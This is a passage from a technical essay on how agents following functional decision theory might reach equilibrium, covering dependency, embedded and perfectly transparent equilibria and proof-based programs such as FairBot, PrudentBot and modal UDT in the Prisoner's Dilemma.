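The threshold is 1/3 if nobody else cooperates (q = 0) and 1/2 if everyone else does (q = 1). It rises with q because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

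So everyone defects below p = 1/3, and everyone cooperates above p = 1/2. Between the two, neither pattern is stable, because a player does better to cooperate when the others defect and to defect when the others cooperate. In equilibrium, cooperating and defecting have the same expected payoff, which happens when a fraction q = (3p − 1)/(1 − p) of the players cooperate. At p = 0.4, a third of them cooperate and each has an expected payoff of 1.8. If more than a third cooperated, defecting would do better, and if fewer did, cooperating would.

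Across this range, the expected payoff in equilibrium is 12p − 3, which rises steadily from 1 to 3. So in this game, small changes in dependence don't cause a jump in the players' payoffs.

The dollar payoffs in the FDT paper give a very different result. Defecting there gains $1,000 whatever the other player does, while the other player's cooperation is worth $1,000,000. Cooperating is better when p × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000, so the threshold is p = 0.001 for every q. An FDT agent that gave its opponent a 1% chance of being its twin, and was sure that anyone else would defect, would still cooperate. Cooperation looks robust in the original twin story partly because the other player's cooperation is worth 1,000 times as much as the gain from defecting.

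For an FDT agent, p is the probability that the other player's choice would change if the output of the agent's own decision function changed. It can be much lower than the rate at which the two players agree. Two players who each independently cooperate 95% of the time make the same choice in 90.5% of their games, but p is zero. An evidential decision theorist would also count correlations from other sources, such as a shared upbringing that makes both players generous, so a result about evidential players carries over to FDT only if the correlation reflects subjunctive dependence.

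The thresholds also depend on what the other player copies. If both players use the same random numbers, a copy reproduces my choice, as above. If each player randomizes independently, a copy reproduces only my strategy, the probability with which I cooperate. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for the second case to model how language models reason about similar opponents. A strategy that everyone uses meets this standard if no player gains by switching to another, assuming that each other player makes the same switch with probability b. At b = 0 this is the condition for a Nash equilibrium, and at b = 1 it selects the symmetric optimum.

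With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the standard permits universal defection only when b is at most 1/4 and universal cooperation only when b is at least 2/3. The range where neither is stable is wider than before because players can now try small changes in probability, which may raise their payoff even when switching outright doesn't. At b = 0.4, everyone cooperates with probability 3/7. Some strategy always meets the standard in this game, but Kundu and colleagues show that in other symmetric games there may be none when b is strictly between 0 and 1, even though an equilibrium always exists for Nash players and for exact copies.

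### A signal of similarity

If agents could measure how similar they are, they wouldn't have to assume it. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) study two people, called principals, who each submit a policy to play a game for them. Before acting, each policy receives a noisy measurement of how different the two policies are. Oesterheld and colleagues treat the principals' choice of policies as an ordinary game and look for its Nash equilibria, to avoid philosophical disputes about what the agents themselves should do. The policies don't have to follow FDT, and the measurement links them causally, because changing one policy changes what the other observes.

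In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates gives the other player G, and a player who defects gives themselves 1. So each player gets G if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Each policy is defined by a threshold. It cooperates if the number it receives is at or below the threshold and defects otherwise. The difference between two policies is the gap between their thresholds, and the noise is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

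Suppose both thresholds are 1, so that both policies always cooperate, and one principal lowers hers by a small amount δ. Her policy now receives numbers higher by δ and compares them with a threshold lower by δ, so it defects with probability 2δ. The other policy receives the same increase and defects with probability δ. She gains 2δ from her own defections and loses Gδ from her opponent's. If G is at least 2, she doesn't benefit from the change, and mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium between the principals, although it isn't one in the underlying game.

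With this noise and G of at least 2, any pair of equal thresholds between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium, and so is any pair at or below 0, where both policies always defect. If the noise instead follows a bell curve and G is 2, the thresholds in any equilibrium must be equal and no higher than the curve's peak, so each policy cooperates only half the time even in the best equilibrium. Principals who were exact copies following FDT would do better, because they would choose their thresholds together and raise them until both policies almost always cooperated.

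Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. Any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent is an equilibrium under some measure of difference. The measure is 0 only when both principals have submitted the intended policies. Those policies play their parts in the outcome when the measure is 0 and punish each other when it is 1. With G at 2, one player can always cooperate in equilibrium while the other cooperates only two thirds of the time. However, supporting this outcome may require a measure that counts a policy as different from an exact copy of itself.

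More sensible measures rule out such lopsided results in some games. Suppose the measure treats the players alike, never rates a policy as closer to another policy than to its own copy, and reveals little about the opponent when its value is high. Suppose also that the game is symmetric and that each player's action adds a separate amount to each payoff. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on must then give both players the same payoff. Roughly, a principal who was doing worse could gain by submitting a copy of the other's policy. In the FDT paper's dollar payoffs, each action does add a separate amount. Payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 don't meet this condition, because the gain from defecting depends on what the other player does.

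Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether learning could find these equilibria by training neural networks on a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperating and defecting are themselves complicated functions to learn. Full mutual cooperation gave each network a payoff of −1, and mutual defection gave each −5. The two networks took turns adjusting to each other. When they began from random settings, they generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of −5.257 over 26 runs, because a network gains nothing by cooperating with similar opponents until its opponent does the same.

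Oesterheld and colleagues then tried pretraining each network to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. This taught the networks to cooperate when the difference was small and to move towards defection as it grew. In 26 of 28 runs, the networks then reached a partly cooperative equilibrium. The average payoff was about −2.77, and the two players' payoffs typically differed by about 0.04. But the networks had cooperated almost fully after pretraining, and lost part of that cooperation once each began adjusting to the other.

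## How can equilibrium be defined for FDT agents that differ?

Yudkowsky and Soares don't define an equilibrium. Equation (4) gives a single agent's decision, using a graph that already models the other players. That is enough for exact copies, because the shared function's output is everyone's strategy. When agents have different goals or beliefs, each solves a different problem, so we need a condition for when their solutions are consistent with each other.

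### A fixed point of policies and graphs

The natural candidate is a set of policies, each of which is optimal according to its owner's graph, where all the graphs are accurate. Let πᵢ be agent i's policy, and let Rᵢ(π) be the policies that the others would follow, according to agent i's graph, if agent i's decision function output π. The policies form an equilibrium if, for every agent i,

uᵢ(πᵢ, Rᵢ(πᵢ)) ≥ uᵢ(π, Rᵢ(π)) for every policy π

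and each Rᵢ is correct, both about what the others do and about what they would do if agent i's function had a different output. This is a fixed point because the agents use their graphs to choose their policies, and the graphs are accurate only if they match the policies chosen.

If no agent's choice depends on any other's, Rᵢ(π) is the same for every π, and the condition is the Nash test. If the agents are exact copies in a symmetric game, everyone plays π in Rᵢ(π), and the condition gives the symmetric optimum. The condition also excludes the earlier mismatch, in which only Row's graph linked the two players' choices, because Row's graph was wrong about Column.

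Such an equilibrium may not exist, and Kundu and colleagues' partly similar players sometimes have none. Nash's existence proof relies on the fact that if two strategies are equally good against fixed opponents, any mixture of them is just as good. This fails when the opponents' strategies change along with one's own. For example, copies that must keep to the same side of the road do worse by tossing coins than by always keeping left or always keeping right.

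The graphs also have to be consistent with one another. Suppose Row and Column run different but related functions, and each draws an arrow from its own function's output to the other's. In a single graph, these arrows form a loop, and the "do" operator in its standard form needs a graph without loops. Copies avoid this because a single variable stands for both outputs. For agents that only resemble each other, we could draw arrows from a common source to both outputs, but then setting Row's output would leave Column's unchanged. We could also treat resemblance as a chance that the two run the same function, with a separate graph for each possibility.

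The hardest problem is deviations that never happen. Suppose both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are certain to cooperate. Experience can confirm that Row's graph correctly predicts what Column does. But cooperating, which gives Row 3, is optimal only if Column would have defected had Row's function output "defect". In that case, defecting would give Row 1. If Column would still have cooperated, defecting would give Row 5. Row never defects, so observing the players' behaviour can't settle which is true. Three published definitions deal with this problem differently, though none was designed for FDT.

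### Dependency equilibrium

Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situation*, tried to justify cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma by dropping the assumption that the players' choices are statistically independent. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, gives a shorter account for two players, Ann and Bob. It starts from a joint probability distribution p over their actions. As a first attempt, p is a dependency equilibrium if, for every action a that Ann takes with positive probability and every alternative a′,

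Σ over b of p(b | a) u(a, b) ≥ Σ over b of p(b | a′) u(a′, b)

and the same holds for Bob. Here u is Ann's payoff, and p(b | a) is the probability that Bob does b given that Ann does a. The left side is what Ann should expect if she learns that she does a, and the right side is what she should expect if she learns that she does a′. In the Nash test, Bob's probabilities would be the same on both sides.

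If Ann never does a′, the probability p(b | a′) is undefined, because calculating it means dividing by zero. Spohn therefore looks at distributions close to p. In his official definition, p is a dependency equilibrium if some sequence of distributions p₁, p₂, … converges to p, gives every pair of actions a positive probability, and satisfies

lim Σ over b of pᵣ(b | a) u(a, b) ≥ lim Σ over b of pᵣ(b | a′) u(a′, b)

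for every a with p(a) > 0 and every a′, again with the matching condition for Bob. The limits are taken as r grows.

To see that mutual cooperation qualifies, take a small number e and give the four outcomes these probabilities:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 − e | e² |
| **Defect** | e² | e − 2e² |

A player cooperates with probability 1 − e + e², so the expected payoff given cooperation is 3(1 − e)/(1 − e + e²). The player defects with probability e − e², so the expected payoff given defection is (5e² + e − 2e²)/(e − e²) = (1 + 3e)/(1 − e). As e approaches zero, these expected payoffs approach 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and the distribution approaches certain mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation is therefore a dependency equilibrium.

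This works because in the rare cases where one player defects, the other nearly always does too. If each player defected by accident with probability e, independently of the other, the distribution would still approach certain mutual cooperation as e shrinks, but defecting would be worth 5 − 4e and the sequence would fail the test. Spohn's definition requires only that some sequence pass, but for an FDT agent the sequence would have to reflect what the other player would actually do.

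Spohn notes that every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium, because p can make the players' choices independent. Every finite game therefore has at least one dependency equilibrium. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, extends the concept to players who are unsure of one another's values, and shows that a dependency equilibrium with independent actions is a Nash equilibrium.

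There are usually many other equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player might cooperate half the time, with a 5/7 chance that the other cooperates if she does and a 2/7 chance if she defects. Each action then has an expected payoff of 15/7, so neither player has reason to prefer one. Spohn finds a continuous range of such equilibria in his version of the game, and mutual cooperation is the best of them.

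He also compares three kinds of equilibrium in Chicken, using the payoffs above (7, 6, 2 and 0). Both drivers can get at most 14/3 in a Nash equilibrium with equal payoffs, 5¼ in a correlated equilibrium, and 6 in a dependency equilibrium, where both swerve. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator privately recommends an action to each player, and neither can gain by disobeying while the other obeys. The recommendations are correlated, but a player who considers disobeying still holds the other's behaviour fixed, so the only correlated equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection.

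Dependence doesn't always help a player. Suppose Ann and Bob each choose heads or tails, and Bob wins if they match while Ann wins if they don't. In one dependency equilibrium they always match, half the time on heads and half on tails. Ann always loses, but she has no reason to prefer either action, because each comes with a matching choice by Bob. An FDT agent in Ann's place would have to accept losing if Bob can reliably predict her, but she might be able to avoid it if the matches had some other cause.

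Spohn admits that his equilibria "seem to be causal nonsense", since Ann's choice would have to depend on Bob's and Bob's on Ann's. He answers that correlated choices can have a common cause. *Dependency Equilibria*, a later paper by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus with the same main title, applies this to the two prisoners. They have committed crimes together for years, so they had plenty of time to form what the paper calls entangled beliefs before the police separated them. Their choices can therefore be correlated without either prisoner influencing the other after the separation.

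This explains how the correlation could arise, but it's less clear why the prisoners should preserve it. According to Spohn, they are free to break the entanglement, in which case they defect. But a prisoner who could break it while the other kept cooperating would get 5 instead of 3. Exact copies don't have this incentive, because if one breaks the entanglement, so does the other.

One advantage of Spohn's definition is that it doesn't require the players to be in the same position. The *evidential equilibrium* that al-Nowaihi and Dhami proposed in 2015 doesn't require this either. In it, each player takes the action with the best expected payoff, given what that action indicates about the others. Spohn and colleagues consider one version of it the closest concept to their own. The two differ mainly in interpretation, since al-Nowaihi and Dhami wanted to describe how people really reason,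 including their biases, while Spohn thinks that ideally rational players could reason this way.

### Embedded and subjective embedded equilibrium

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) adapts Spohn's idea to agents that learn by prediction. These agents predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. They assign probabilities to possible "universes", each a complete account of how all the agents behave. Within any one universe, the agents choose independently in each round. But an agent doesn't know which universe it is in, so its own action is evidence about which one it is, and therefore about what the others are doing. Meulemans and colleagues call such agents embedded because the agents treat themselves as part of the world they are predicting.

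In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs give the right probabilities for everything that actually happens. Each agent also needs beliefs about what the others would do if it took an action that it never takes. These beliefs come from a limit like Spohn's, and each agent may use its own limit.

The paper's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins. Each agent's beliefs are the limit, as ε goes to zero, of beliefs that give mutual cooperation a probability of 1 − ε and mutual defection a probability of ε. So each agent believes that the other cooperates if and only if it does itself. Cooperating is then the best response, so both cooperate, and neither sees anything that contradicts its beliefs.

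In an *embedded equilibrium*, the agents base their beliefs about actions they don't take on a common distribution q over the universes that fit the known relations between them, such as genetic kinship or a rule that everyone must run the same policy. The actual universe must be one of these. An agent judges any action it takes with positive probability by the true probabilities, and any other action by conditioning q on that action. The agents are in equilibrium if each one's policy is the best available by these judgments. Mutual cooperation between the twins is also an embedded equilibrium, because a single distribution supplies both twins' beliefs about what would happen if they defected.

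Meulemans and colleagues prove that every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective embedded equilibrium. The converse fails, as a small game shows. Row and Column each choose one of three cafés. A player who goes to the first café gets 2. A player who goes to the second or third gets 5, except that Row gets nothing if Column is in the same café, and Column gets nothing if Row is in the other of those two. Suppose both go to the first café. Row believes that if she went to the second or third, Column would be there too. Column believes that if he went to either, Row would be in the other one. Each therefore expects to get nothing by switching, so both stay, and they never observe anything that contradicts their beliefs. This makes their choices a subjective embedded equilibrium.

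No shared distribution could support both beliefs, however, because Row stays in the first café only if the two are usually together when both are elsewhere, and Column stays only if they are usually apart then. So this isn't an embedded equilibrium. The fixed point for FDT policies rules out more than this kind of disagreement, because it requires the agents' beliefs about untaken actions to be true as well as shared.

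The difference matters even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium whenever q implies that a player who defects meets a cooperator no more than half the time. Suppose that, under q, the two players choose independently and each cooperates with probability 1/3. If both in fact cooperate, each knows that the other does. But defection never occurs in the actual universe, so a player considering it uses q and expects the other to cooperate with probability 1/3, which makes defecting worth only 7/3. Both players therefore keep cooperating, even though neither's choice depends on the other's. An FDT agent with an accurate graph would see that the other player would cooperate even if it defected, so it would defect and get 5.

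A different choice of q can avoid this result. If q holds the other players' actual policies fixed, the test becomes the Nash test. But then the choice of q has to be based on facts about how the agents are related, which the definition takes as given, much as FDT takes its graph as given.

### Equilibrium under perfect prediction

Fourny's definition in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* uses no probabilities. He assumes that in every possible world, the players are rational and know each other's strategies. So if Row had chosen differently, Column would have known and would still have acted rationally. He calls an outcome consistent with these assumptions a Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium.

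To find it, one deletes outcomes in rounds. This example from the paper isn't symmetric:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| **Middle** | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

Row can guarantee herself 5 by playing Bottom, and Column can guarantee himself 3 by playing Right. A rational player who foresaw a worse outcome would have switched, so we delete every outcome that gives Row less than 5 or Column less than 3. That leaves Top–Left, Bottom–Centre and Bottom–Right. Among these outcomes, Row is sure of 6 if she plays Top, and Column is sure of 8 if he plays Left. Only Top–Left gives Row at least 6 and Column at least 8, so it is the equilibrium.

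Both players do better at Top–Left than at the Nash equilibrium, Bottom–Right, where they get 5 and 6. Top–Left fails the Nash test because Row could switch to Bottom and get 7. On Fourny's assumptions this switch wouldn't work, because Column would have known that Row was playing Bottom and wouldn't have played Left, which would give Column 0.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee 1 by defecting, so the two outcomes in which only one player cooperates disappear in the first round. Cooperating then guarantees 3, so mutual defection disappears too. Only mutual cooperation remains, which is Hofstadter's answer, but Fourny reaches it without using the symmetry of the game.

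He proves that a game has at most one such equilibrium if players use only pure strategies and no player is indifferent between two outcomes. Without ties, every round deletes at least one outcome until at most one remains. The equilibrium is also Pareto-optimal, since any outcome better for both players would also have survived every round.

But the equilibrium may not exist. When Fourny checked 12 million games with three strategies for each player, about 9 million had one. Chicken has none with the payoffs used above. Each driver can guarantee 2 by swerving, so the first round deletes the crash. After that, a driver who goes straight is guaranteed 7, and no outcome gives both drivers 7, so the second round deletes all the remaining outcomes.

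Exact copies have no such trouble with Chicken, since both swerve. If one copy went straight, the other would too. In Fourny's setting, the other driver would instead have foreseen this and swerved. So perfect prediction is a different kind of dependence from running the same function, even though both lead to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

An equilibrium is easier to guarantee when players move in turn and see every earlier move. For these games, *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) proves that an equilibrium of this kind exists, is unique and is Pareto-optimal, again provided there are no ties. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) extends the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium to games where players may not see all the earlier moves.

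Fourny's approach also has the problem of supposing the impossible, since the players work out what would follow from outcomes they then prove can't happen. He handles this with "impossible possible worlds", in which the laws of logic may fail. He conjectures that players can't be logically omniscient, rational and informed of each other's strategies in every world at once.

### Conditioning or intervening

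For an FDT agent, the main question about each definition is whether the players condition on an alternative action, as in evidential decision theory, or intervene on their function's output, as in equation (4).

| Equilibrium | How an agent evaluates another action | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point of FDT policies | Sets its function's output and follows the arrows | Logical |
| Dependency equilibrium | Conditions a joint distribution on the action | Evidential |
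| Embedded and subjective embedded equilibrium | Conditions its beliefs about universes on the action | Evidential |
| Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium | Supposes that the others would have foreseen the action and responded rationally | Counterfactual, without an intervention on a shared function |

Conditioning and intervening sometimes give the same result. If Ann and Bob are exact copies, learning that Ann defects and setting the shared function's output to "defect" both imply that Bob defects. In general, a dependency equilibrium passes the FDT test if p(b | a) equals p(b | do(Ann's function outputs a)) for every action a available to Ann, including those she never takes, and the same holds for Bob.

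Suppose Alice and Beth have never met and run unrelated decision functions, but had the same schoolteacher. The teacher nearly always gave pupils a habit of cooperating, but occasionally gave a whole class a habit of defecting. The pupils rarely act against their habits. Let Alice and Beth's choices have the probabilities in the table for mutual cooperation above, with e = 0.01. If Alice cooperates, the chance that Beth does too is about 99.99%, and if Alice defects, it is about 1%. An evidential decision theorist in Alice's position who doesn't know which habit she has expects just under 3 from cooperating and about 1.04 from defecting, so she cooperates. In the limit, mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

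An FDT agent in Alice's position would deviate from this equilibrium by defecting. Beth's choice depends on what the teacher did, not on the output of Alice's function, so Beth cooperates with probability 0.9901 whatever Alice does. Cooperating is therefore worth about 2.97 to Alice, and defecting about 4.96. Beth can reason the same way about Alice, and if both break their habits and defect, they get 1 each.

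Evidential players do better here because they cooperate. But if Alice already knew which habit the teacher had given her, she would learn almost nothing more about Beth from her own choice, and as an evidential decision theorist she would defect too.

The twins show the opposite mismatch. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, so it is also a dependency equilibrium, but FDT twins would cooperate instead. Spohn's definition allows any pattern of dependence that makes the outcome stable, including no dependence at all, while FDT agents have to work with the actual dependence between them. So the guarantee that a dependency equilibrium exists doesn't carry over to FDT.

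Embedded equilibria need the same caution. Meulemans and colleagues count two agents as functionally similar if their policies share information, whether from a common origin or from arriving at similar solutions separately. Two instances of the same AI model would qualify, and they might well be running the same function. But Alice's and Beth's policies also share information, through their habits, so similarity in this sense isn't enough for an FDT agent.

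Fourny's equilibrium gives mutual cooperation in every Prisoner's Dilemma, since it depends only on the payoffs. It doesn't apply to Alice and Beth, because neither predicts the other. It would suit FDT agents whose graphs imply that the others would foresee any output and respond rationally. To know that, an agent needs to know something about how the others decide, which it might learn by reading their source code.

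## Can FDT agents with unlimited computing power prove that they will cooperate?

The earlier sections took the dependence between agents as given, either as arrows in a graph or as a joint distribution. An agent that can read the other's source code may instead derive the dependence by proving theorems about what the two programs output. With unlimited proof search, some simple programs can prove that they will cooperate with each other. The closest formal version of FDT also cooperates with a copy of itself, but only because it can't prove in advance that it will.

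### Program equilibrium

Tennenholtz proposed program equilibrium in 2004. Two principals each submit a program to play a game for them. Each program reads the other's source code and outputs an action, and the principals get the game's usual payoffs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, so neither principal can gain by submitting a different program while the other's program stays the same. The other program's action may still change, because the program can respond to the code it reads.

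The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, which Howard and McAfee had described before Tennenholtz. It cooperates if the other program's source code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. A program can refer to its own source code through a standard technique called quining. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two CliqueBots get 3 each. If one principal submits a program with different source code, the other's CliqueBot defects and the first principal gets at most 1, so the two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium.

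Two CliqueBots defect against each other if their source code differs by even an extra space, or if one is translated into another programming language. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues point out in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) that a principal could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would then have to work out in advance which programs deserve cooperation. A program could instead run the other program to see what it does, but if both try this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

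### Löb's theorem

A program can also find out what another program does by proving it. Barasz and colleagues use Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers, so PA can express claims such as "this program outputs *cooperate*" and "there is a PA proof of φ". The second claim is written □φ. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) distinguishes it from PA ⊢ φ, which is our statement, made from outside PA, that PA proves φ.

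Löb's theorem connects the two:

If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ

In words, if PA can prove that φ is true provided that φ has a proof in PA, then PA can prove φ. So PA proves □φ → φ only for the sentences φ that it can prove. This is surprising because most mathematicians believe that whatever PA proves is true, so one might expect PA to prove □φ → φ for every φ. PA can also prove a version of Löb's theorem about itself, □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

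The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ, and add "φ is false" to PA as an axiom. The enlarged system can prove that PA has no proof of φ. If PA has no proof of φ, then adding "φ is false" to PA leads to no contradiction, so the enlarged system can prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must therefore be inconsistent. This means that "φ is false" contradicts the axioms of PA, so PA proves φ.

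### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the other program cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. If PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property unexploitable.

When FairBot plays against itself, each side cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Slepnev showed that both cooperate, although mutual defection also seems consistent with this rule. Let φ be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If PA proves φ, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, which makes φ true. PA can verify this from FairBot's code, so PA ⊢ (□φ → φ). By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ, so both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

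This argument relies on the two programs being identical, but Barasz and colleagues give another that doesn't. Let FairBot₁ and FairBot₂ be two differently written versions of FairBot, and let p be "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and q be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁".

1. By the definition of FairBot, PA proves □q → p and □p → q.
2. So PA proves that if □p and □q both hold, then p and q both hold.
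3. A proof of "p and q" yields a proof of each part, so PA proves that □(p and q) implies both □p and □q.
4. Combining these, PA proves □(p and q) → (p and q).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "p and q".

The proof uses only two facts about the code, the implications in step 1, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate. Their proof systems can differ too, as long as both can prove everything that some common core such as PA can prove, and the core can verify the steps above. Barasz and colleagues mention an extreme case in which two FairBots cooperate even though one's system has the extra axiom that PA is consistent and the other's has the extra axiom that PA is inconsistent.

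The FairBot with the false axiom can still be exploited. Suppose its opponent cooperates only if PA contains a proof that 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, there is no such proof, so the opponent defects. But this FairBot can "prove" that the opponent cooperates, so it cooperates and gets nothing. A shared core is enough for two FairBots to cooperate, but a FairBot also needs its own system to be sound to avoid being exploited by other agents.

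Löb's theorem can lead to mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation, depending on which action requires a proof. CupodBot, another program that Duclaux and colleagues discuss, defects if it can prove that the other program defects, and cooperates otherwise. The argument for FairBot, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", shows that two CupodBots defect against each other.

Two FairBots form a program equilibrium because neither principal can gain by submitting a different program. No program exploits FairBot, and exploiting it is the only way a principal could get more than 3.

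### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. An FDT agent would defect, since CooperateBot's action doesn't depend on the agent's function. Barasz and colleagues also think that defecting is right, and give a joking example. A cold virus could have mutated into something that would put you in hospital, but it didn't. Payoffs could be chosen that make the virus a CooperateBot, but nobody would infect their friends to repay it.

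PrudentBot corrects this. It cooperates if two conditions hold, and defects otherwise:

- PA proves that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the other program defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself. Like FairBot, PrudentBot is unexploitable if PA is sound.

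Barasz and colleagues prove that a program needs something like the test against DefectBot to cooperate with FairBot but not with CooperateBot. Take a program whose action depends only on what PA can prove about how the opponent acts towards it. If PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. PA proves the same about CooperateBot, so the program cooperates with both. To treat them differently, it has to check how they act towards some other program.

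The stronger system is also necessary. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so proving that FairBot defects requires assuming that PA is consistent. PA+1 has this assumption as an axiom, but PA can't prove it. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it couldn't prove that its own copy defects against DefectBot, and the two copies would defect against each other. PA+1 can prove that FairBot and PrudentBot both defect against DefectBot. The remaining condition then creates the same loop as between two FairBots, and Löb's theorem again gives cooperation.

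PrudentBot relies on both PA and PA+1 being sound. It also treats an opponent's defection against DefectBot as a sign that the opponent's cooperation is conditional, which can be wrong. A program might defect against DefectBot's exact code but cooperate with every other program. PrudentBot would cooperate with this program and get a payoff of 3, while an FDT agent would defect and get 5.

No program does best against every opponent, because for any program X, one can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. Barasz and colleagues looked for a weaker standard of optimality that PrudentBot might meet, but didn't find a satisfactory one.

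### What these programs leave out

FairBot and PrudentBot don't follow FDT, because they don't maximise anything. Their code contains no payoffs. If each player's payoff for mutual defection rose to 4 while the payoff for mutual cooperation stayed at 3, two FairBots would still cooperate. Their principals would have to notice the change and submit different programs.

They are also written for a single game, the prisoner's dilemma. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends the definitions to other games, and its author knew of no earlier work that did. Barasz and colleagues warn that in other games, the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot leave the players with a coordination or bargaining problem and no guidance on how to solve it.

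Program equilibrium doesn't depend on FDT either. As in Oesterheld and colleagues' similarity games, the link between the two programs is causal, so principals who follow causal decision theory can use it too. These results show that proofs can support cooperation, but not that an agent choosing by equation (4) would cooperate. For that, the agent has to work out from the payoffs that cooperating is better.

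### UDT based on proofs

Soares and Fallenstein describe an algorithm that does this. It is a version of UDT, and it comes closest to a formal definition of what FDT recommends. The algorithm receives the code of an agent, A(), and of the agent's environment, E(), which includes any other players. It has a list of possible outcomes, from best to worst, and a list of policies. Starting with the best outcome o, it goes through the policies and returns the first policy π for which PA proves

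A() = π → E() = o

If it finds no such proof for any policy, it moves on to the next outcome. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it returns the first policy on its list.

An agent can run this algorithm on its own code. Like an FDT agent, it then considers what would follow if its own function returned π, but it doesn't need a graph to do so. If another player runs a copy of A(), even a disguised one, the agent can prove this and use it to work out the outcome, so it doesn't have to be told which parts of its environment depend on its choice.

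*From halting oracles to modal logic* translates Slepnev's version of this agent into provability logic, the formal study of what systems like PA can prove about their own proofs. The translated agent is known as modal UDT. The translation is useful because an ordinary computer can work out how such agents act against each other, as Barasz and colleagues explain, even though it couldn't carry out their unlimited searches.

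### Playing against an exact copy

Suppose A() plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. PA can prove from the code that A() gets 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects.

The search starts with the payoff of 5. If PA proved "if A() defects, it gets 5", then A() would defect and get 1, so PA would have proved something false. PA would also have proved something false if it proved "if A() cooperates, it gets 5". So if PA is sound, the search finds no proof for 5 and moves on to 3. There it finds the proof that cooperating yields 3. It finds no proof that defecting yields 3, because A() would act on that proof and make it false. So A() cooperates, and so does the copy.

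However, PA can't prove that A() cooperates. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. If PA could prove that A() cooperates, it could also prove that A() doesn't defect, and therefore that "if A() defects, it gets 5". The search would then stop at 5, a payoff that neither policy yields against a copy. Someone who trusts PA can see from this reasoning that A() will cooperate, but none of the proofs A() searches through shows it.

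Cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma never yields 5 against any opponent, so a similar argument shows that PA can never prove that A() cooperates. FairBot cooperates only if it finds such a proof, so it defects against A(). A() and FairBot therefore fail to cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates with its own copies.

### Playing against a differently written version

The other player, B(), may run the same algorithm as A() but with different source code. A() and B() then each search for proofs about themselves and their own payoffs. Combining Löb's theorem with Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm shows that their choices match.

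Let S be the sentence "A() and B() choose the same action", and suppose that PA proves S. Because the game is symmetric, whenever PA proves that A() gets a certain payoff if it takes a certain action, PA also proves the same about B(). The two searches then succeed at the same point or both fail, so A() and B() choose the same action. PA can verify this reasoning, so PA ⊢ (□S → S), and by Löb's theorem PA proves S. The rest of the argument is the same as for an exact copy, so both cooperate.

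But this only works if the two agents check their policies in the same order. Suppose that A() checks "cooperate" first and B() checks "defect" first. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so each search would succeed on the first policy it checked, and A() would cooperate while B() defected. So if PA proved that the agents act alike, it would also prove its own consistency, which it can't do.

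Translating the two agents into provability logic shows that neither finds a proof about either action at any payoff, so each returns the first policy on its list. A() cooperates and gets nothing, while B() defects and gets 5. So unlike FairBot, this agent is exploitable, even by a program that differs from it only in the order of its list.

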